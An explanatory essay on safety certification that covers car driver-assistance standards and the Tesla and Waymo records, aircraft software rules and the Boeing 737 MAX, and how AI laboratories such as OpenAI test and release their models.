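The detailed methods for making a car's electronics safe come from industry standards, which are voluntary in the United States. Elsewhere, a manufacturer can use compliance with them as evidence when it applies for type approval.

The oldest of them, ISO 26262, deals with harm caused by faults in a car's electronics or software. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard in three ways. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for probably fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1 for situations a car hardly ever meets to E4 for those that make up more than a tenth of its driving time. Controllability is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard sets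 the level with a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a fault makes a lane-keeping system steer towards oncoming traffic on a country road:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, driver holding the wheel | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
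| Faster drift, driver holding the wheel | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Slow drift, nobody at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The fault in the first and last rows is the same, but an attentive driver lowers the requirement by two levels. At level D, a hardware failure that creates the hazard should happen less than once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the rate allowed at level B. The software also needs more demanding tests and more independent review than at level B. A maker that counts on the driver can build to the lower level, but this is reasonable only if drivers are watching.

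Under ISO 26262, makers must also consider whether their software tools could introduce errors that nobody would notice. A company that follows the standard and lets coding agents write vehicle software, as Nuro might, would have to show that later checks catch the agents' mistakes.

ISO 26262 covers faults, so it does not apply to a working camera blinded by the sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system for the known hazards and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. That search has no natural end, which makes ISO 21448 much harder to satisfy than ISO 26262.

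UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case has to address, but sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. It also requires the company to keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use. The newest of these documents is ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from 2024 on AI components. It covers, for example, whether the training data include the conditions the car will meet.

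### Tesla and the attentive driver

Tesla introduced its Autopilot driver assistance in 2015. In October 2020 it gave a few customers a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, and two years later it opened the beta to any North American customer who had paid for it. A "beta" is a version of software that users try while the developers are still finding its faults. Tesla replaced the label with "Supervised" in 2024 and has kept improving the system through updates.

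The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when it goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits and needs no driver. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) states that a Level 2 driver "remains fully responsible at all times". In ISO 26262 terms, the product depends on its hazards being controllable.

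Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because FSD Beta could break traffic laws, for instance by rolling through stop signs. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla issued software updates for both recalls. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, linking foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the December update had worked, because updated cars had kept crashing.

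In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by FSD, covering nearly 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove into an intersection against a red light after coming to a complete stop. Others moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

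Fifty-eight reports from so many cars are weak evidence of how often this happens, because many are unproven complaints and most drivers who correct an error never report it. The more important question in the investigation is whether drivers had time to correct the car's errors. Some of the lane changes reportedly came with little notice, and a driver can't act as a check on a manoeuvre that is over before she understands it.

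Another investigation concerns how Tesla's driver-assistance software handles poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone, with software that is meant to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the picture. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In some further crashes, disclosed in Tesla's answers to the agency, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

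The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla began work on an improvement to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it submitted its crash report. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, according to Chakraborty. Electrek counts a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting as the third federal investigation of FSD at the time.

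Such a crash can happen even when nothing in these cars is broken. ISO 21448 addresses this type of hazard, which a company is least likely to find by testing in good weather.

#### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its driver assistance makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. If the two figures were comparable, Autopilot would be about nine times as safe.

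Crash rates with Autopilot and crash rates for ordinary driving are not comparable, mainly because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose drivers crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and a driver-assistance system has no effect. If 95 per cent of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, its users will crash about once every 3 million miles. If ordinary drivers do 30 per cent of their miles on motorways, they will crash about once every 680,000 miles, so the system will appear more than four times as safe as ordinary driving.

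Tesla also counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national average includes many milder ones. Its cars are newer than average, and an alert driver who prevents a crash improves the software's record. These differences don't show that the software makes driving more dangerous. NHTSA also found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently, and may have led to under-reporting for part of the period the agency examined.

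### A taxi without a brake pedal

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had reached that conclusion, described in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit will consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

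One federal standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA asked Tesla how the Cybercab met this standard, among 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline, but its public response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

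Tesla holds that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). The argument is respectable, since a pedal is no use in a car that nobody drives. Tesla can also point to a notice from NHTSA (2020), which says makers need not design vehicles to work with the agency's test procedures, but the notice does not exempt them from the standards themselves. Type approval would have required the authority to settle the question before the car carried passengers, whereas self-certification allows the car to carry them while NHTSA is still reviewing Tesla's answers.

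The braking rule also doesn't cover how well the car drives. Under federal law, Tesla must therefore justify the missing pedal before it has to provide any evidence about the software that has replaced the driver. NHTSA is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, but its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes.

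Claims Journal reported in October that Tesla planned to expand its robotaxi service to Dallas in November and to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year. The fleet also includes Model Y cars, some with a human monitor on board.

Tesla's billions of miles of supervised driving are useful for training this software and finding its faults. They are much weaker evidence that it can drive alone, because a person was supposed to be ready to step in throughout.

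### Waymo's expansion by stages

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and considered selling a motorway assistant like the one Tesla later sold. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had let employees try the assistant about five years earlier. Cameras in the cars showed some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. The company dropped the assistant and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver's attention.

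Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in 15 American cities. Before entering a new city, it runs trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025. Its cars use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras "aren't enough". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, though the crashes in glare and dust give the claim some support.

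In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's main finding, that the cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports an even larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists.

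Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the number of crashes people would have had on the same roads. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only very large errors, all in the same direction, would remove a gap of this size.

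Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries but still weak evidence about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three in the distance Waymo has covered. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes that other drivers started.

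### Repairs that did not hold

A good average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo cars failed to recognise closures and drove past them, according to the company's recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents the next day. In June the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to the notice, part of the cause was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo had paused freeway driving and resumed it on 25 June, nine days after it began updating the software, according to a copy of the federal recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

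In the autumn, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

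Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy when it filed. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

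In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early, and that all the affected cars had received corrected software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the correction.

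Waymo evidently looks for faults and reports them, which is a good sign about its safety culture. It seems weaker at checking that its repairs work, as NASA's engineers were with the shuttle's O-rings. Construction zones vary so much that a car can handle every closure in a test and still misread the next one. A few months without an incident are therefore poor evidence that an update has worked, especially when the fault was rare to begin with.

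California's response also shows that American car law goes beyond federal self-certification. The state requires a permit for driverless cars, so it could restrict Waymo's at once without first proving a defect. By then, NHTSA had been investigating FSD in poor visibility for two years.

### The case for early deployment

As with medical devices, delaying automated cars could lead to more deaths, since some 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared introducing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the early start saved more lives. Over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, partly because experience with cars on the road helps improve later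 versions.

The RAND study is a strong argument against waiting for automated cars to be nearly perfect. If they did a tenth of American driving and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. But if they were 10 per cent more dangerous, they would kill about 400 more people a year. Someone therefore has to find out whether they are safer, and the study's early introduction happens only after they are.

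This is hard to learn before deployment, given the figure of 275 million miles. A company can learn it during deployment if it starts with few cars on easier roads, publishes its crashes, and expands only while the results are good. Waymo has broadly done this, so the case for early deployment does not favour Tesla's approach over Waymo's. Tesla could reply that a supervised system reaches millions of drivers long before robotaxis reach most towns. That would save many lives if drivers were safer with the software than without it, but Tesla's published figures are not enough to determine whether they are.

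### Consumer software or American law

Tesla seems to have taken its approach from consumer software. It labels features as beta, uses customers as testers and fixes faults by download. Another explanation is that any company would do the same where the law lets it sell a product before validating it.

FSD's wide release in North America clearly depended on the law there. Tesla's European customers still could not use the system at the end of 2025, more than three years after that release. But the law cannot be the whole explanation, because Waymo has always worked under the same federal rules as Tesla, and so did General Motors. General Motors' Super Cruise system, launched in 2017, at first worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road.

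The carry-over explanation also has trouble accounting for Waymo, which, unlike Tesla, came out of the software industry. Google kept the beta label on its email service for five years, yet its car project dropped driver assistance after watching a few employees misuse it. A background in consumer software evidently does not force a company to treat drivers as testers. Tesla did borrow the software industry's methods, but it seems to have done so by choice.

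Money may explain that choice better. Tesla sells cars to individuals and could charge them for FSD years before it was finished. The driver is legally responsible for supervising the system, and Tesla can now carry out a recall of two million cars with a software download instead of garage visits. Waymo owns its cars and has no driver to blame, so its share of the loss from its errors, in the formula for when validation pays, is close to one, while Tesla's has been much smaller.

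If this explanation is right, Tesla should test its Cybercabs more thoroughly than it tested earlier systems, when it relied on customers to catch errors. Tesla intends to own most of the Cybercabs, and nobody inside them can take over, so it should bear a larger share of any loss. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its testing has improved as long as the company keeps its evidence confidential.

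## Aircraft software certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a government authority has certified its design, including its software. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software worked as its programmers had written it, but it was responding to false sensor readings, and checks on code are poor at catching that kind of fault.

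### From the hazard to the software level

Engineers begin certification by listing the ways each of the aircraft's functions could fail and rating the worst effect of each failure, from none to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Regulators require such failures to be "extremely improbable", which means a chance of roughly one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers can't prove the figure with test flights. They calculate it from how often individual parts fail. For example, if two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

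The failure-rate target applies to the system, not the code, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. A programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and two computers running the same program will both produce it. Regulators therefore look at how carefully engineers specified, wrote and checked the software.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that a separate standard for whole aircraft systems determines the level, and DO-178C then sets the objectives for it. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) says applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

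| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
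| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Engineers must also be able to trace each requirement forward to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This two-way tracing exposes required functions that are missing and code that no requirement calls for. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* dates the practice to the previous version of the standard.

### The Level A coverage test

Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, may open only if the pilot has pulled a lever (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). The program has to evaluate "A and (B or C)". Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but Level A can be met with four tests:

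| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left wheels | C: weight on right wheels | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFF and TFT only in C. The result changes within each pair, so the four tests show that each condition can alter the result by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage.

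At Level B, TTF and FTF would be enough, because the decision is true in one test and false in the other. But if a programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both of those tests and fail TFT.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that is never run is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. The method cannot show that a requirement is safe. If the requirements tell a program to open the thrust reversers with only one set of wheels on the ground, the program will pass its tests by doing so, even if that is dangerous.

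### Why a learned model fits the scheme badly

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, often millions of them. The program that runs the network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. It contains few decisions, so a handful of inputs could satisfy the Level A coverage test and reveal almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway in heavy rain. Engineers also can't trace any one of the trained numbers to a written requirement.

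In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation safety agency similarly says that such behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and that it is inseparable from the training data (EASA, 2026). The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

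### What regulators have proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and address training data quality, robustness and the role of the human user. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not answered them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on systems that may operate with no person present, and took comments on it until 12 August.

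Manufacturers do not have to wait for the final rules. EASA has already applied earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for features its existing rules do not cover.

EASA's paper also covers AI tools that help people do safety work. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the company should qualify it to a standard that matches the risk. An aircraft supplier whose programmers used a coding agent would need to determine which case applied. So might users of Xcert AI, an EASA competition finalist that helps engineers with certification requirements. Xcert AI resembles office software, but an error in its output could end up in the evidence for an aircraft's safety.

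American guidance is less advanced. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety distinguishes a model that stays fixed after training from one that keeps learning in service. The second kind might need continuous monitoring or repeated certification, according to passages quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

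SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard that may fill part of the gap. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE schedules some supporting documents for as late as June 2027 on its *WG-114* page.

The FAA and EASA both want AI to start where failure would do less harm. The FAA plans to gain experience with experimental aircraft and drones before scheduled passenger flights. EASA's proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Regulators chose this order for aviation, whereas no authority set it for offices. The plan is sensible, but a drone's record is good evidence for an airliner only where the two uses are alike. Boeing's regulators had trouble with that kind of comparison.

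### How MCAS gained power

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing first considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, then chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

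The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. The original design worked only at higher speeds and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots reported poor handling near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

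Boeing rated unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Its documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in a simulator in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The assumption about pilots lowered the hazard's rating, as the assumption of an attentive driver did in the car standards.

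The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not simulated the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor sets off. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the pilots faced those alarms while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They landed safely after a third pilot, who was not part of the normal two-person crew but happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the stabiliser.

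The dives violated a broad requirement in Boeing's own design documents. Tests that compare code with its detailed requirements would not have revealed the violation, because the false reading was an input to the code, not an error in it.

### Who checked the safety analysis

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers approve work on its behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to represent the regulator. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second, which needed corrections, and in the same decision let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

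There is a good argument for delegation, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and a regulator could never hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation defended delegation in January 2020. But it also found that communication about the 737 MAX had been fragmented in some cases, and that no one had been required to assess the safety risk of the whole system in operation.

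Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the new one. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that stressing that MCAS was new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA approved the plan.

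Boeing says it repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name, described it as new and told the FAA about its wider operating range. That could be true even though the FAA never understood the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign experts, found that the information had reached disconnected groups within the certification process, and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change at low speed. On the day Boeing's leaders approved the more powerful design, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

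Barkett and colleagues also cite the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on certification concerns. The best-known of these disputes on the 737 MAX was about the risk that debris from a burst engine might cut the rudder cables, so it does not directly explain why the FAA approved MCAS. But it suggests that an FAA engineer with doubts about MCAS could not have counted on much support.

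### The tanker's record

Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing told regulators the system's successful performance there was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX. The two versions shared a name and a purpose but differed in the features that mattered most:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
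| Angle sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to lower the nose | Limited, easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time |
| How the pilot could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out a separate emergency procedure |

Any success with the tanker was therefore evidence for a design with safeguards that the airliner lacked. The tanker also had only a short record, from development and testing, when the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The Air Force did not receive its first KC-46 until nearly two years later, in January 2019.

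Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 after a similar mistake. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. The new rocket's higher speed produced a number too large for the program to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

Reusing evidence is often reasonable, since testing every familiar part from scratch would be wasteful. DO-178C lets engineers cite a program's service history if they can show that the earlier conditions were relevant to the new use. For MCAS, that would have meant listing the differences from the tanker and testing the effect of each, starting with the reliance on a single sensor. Because flying a tanker is also high-stakes, this is not a case of office habits carrying over to the cockpit. But anyone who offers a chatbot's record in drafting letters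 as evidence for medical use makes the same inference, usually between uses that differ much more.

### A valid certificate and a weak safety culture

After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of its MCAS certification. The FAA found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". The House Committee concluded in its report that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was at fault. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The partisan origin matters less for the main facts about MCAS, because the international panel and the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA lacked a full picture of the system.

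Either certification or safety culture can fail while the other seems to be working. In October 2019, the FAA revoked the repair certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The FAA found that the company had failed to follow its own record-keeping procedures since November 2009, so its certificate had remained valid through almost ten years of poor practice.

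Some Boeing employees had good safety habits, but the formal process didn't require anyone to act on their warnings. In December 2015, an employee who represented the FAA asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Staff repeatedly documented the ten-second simulator result between 2015 and 2018. Boeing never reported it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

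In 2020 Congress passed a law that requires makers of large aircraft to disclose safety-critical information when they apply for certification. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* implements that law. The rule should make it harder to withhold a test result like Boeing's, although an engineer still has to recognise that the result matters.

The FAA's handling of a newer system looks more like the process MCAS should have had. In October 2026 the agency proposed special conditions for an automatic take-off system on an Embraer jet, as Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*. The conditions cover the runway distance the aircraft needs, allowing for variation in the speed at which its nose lifts. But Embraer promotes the system as the first of its kind on a commercial passenger jet, so it had no reason to present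 it as old. The process will face a harder test when a manufacturer would save money by calling a new function a small change.

### The record in the regime's favour

Airline travel has become far safer under this regime. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts a passenger's worldwide risk of being killed on a commercial flight at one death per 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977 and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. The figures end before the Jeju Air crash of December 2024 and the Air India crash of June 2025, which together killed more than 400 people, but these crashes do not reverse an improvement of that size.

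Certification does not explain all of the improvement in safety over those decades. Engines became more reliable, and pilot training, weather radar and air traffic control improved as well. Without a comparable period of flying without certified software, we can't know exactly how much difference it made. Still, fatal airliner crashes caused by code that didn't meet its written requirements are extremely rare, which is what DO-178C is meant to achieve. The 737 MAX exposed a weakness in the earlier steps, where people rate the hazard and decide what counts as new.

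Aviation authorities also investigate failures in public and can ground a whole fleet, though they were slow to ground the 737 MAX. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months later. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time they detect a steep angle. No regulator took the first Epic sepsis model out of use, and many hospitals kept using it long after its weaknesses were known.

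## How AI laboratories test and release their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic are software companies that expect some of their products to become dangerous. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

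If loose habits spread from low-stakes to high-stakes work anywhere, they should spread at AI laboratories, because both kinds of work can involve the same model. The model that tidies up a customer's email may also be able to break into a computer network. An airline and a web design firm, by contrast, have different staff and different software.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI used to be more cautious than most software firms. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few passable paragraphs, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

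OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones, so it treated weak models with exaggerated caution as practice. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so its method is now "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing each model while the harm it can do is still modest, watching what goes wrong, and using the lessons to make the next one safer.

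The argument has force because testing is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. A laboratory that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model in a day, the fault will appear about 100 times. If the laboratory first released the model to one user in a hundred, the fault would appear about once a day, and the laboratory would learn of it with a hundredth of the harm.

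This works only if somebody notices the failure, no single failure is too severe to learn from, and the lessons apply to the next model. The third condition matters most, because OpenAI's case for learning from release depends on each model being a modest step beyond the last. Yet OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says rigorous safety cases are hard to write for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings surprises, a good record with one model is weaker evidence about its successor.

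As of late 2026, OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This requirement would put more of the evidence before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the approach is a goal and not yet its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate checks for research, internal use and release to customers.

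*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show, before crossing each one, that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. The company would still learn from customers about things its tests had missed, but it would no longer rely on them to discover whether the basic safeguards worked.

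### The case that laboratories are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four of their mechanisms of drift are present at once in AI laboratories, whereas each historical disaster involved mainly one. They call the laboratories "adolescent institutions", none much more than a decade old, working on systems harder to understand than a rocket or a reactor.

The evidence offered for production pressure is the competition among a handful of companies, and between the United States and China. The companies' own statements support this. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories.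 His interest in a coordinated pause suggests that OpenAI worries about losing ground if it stops first.

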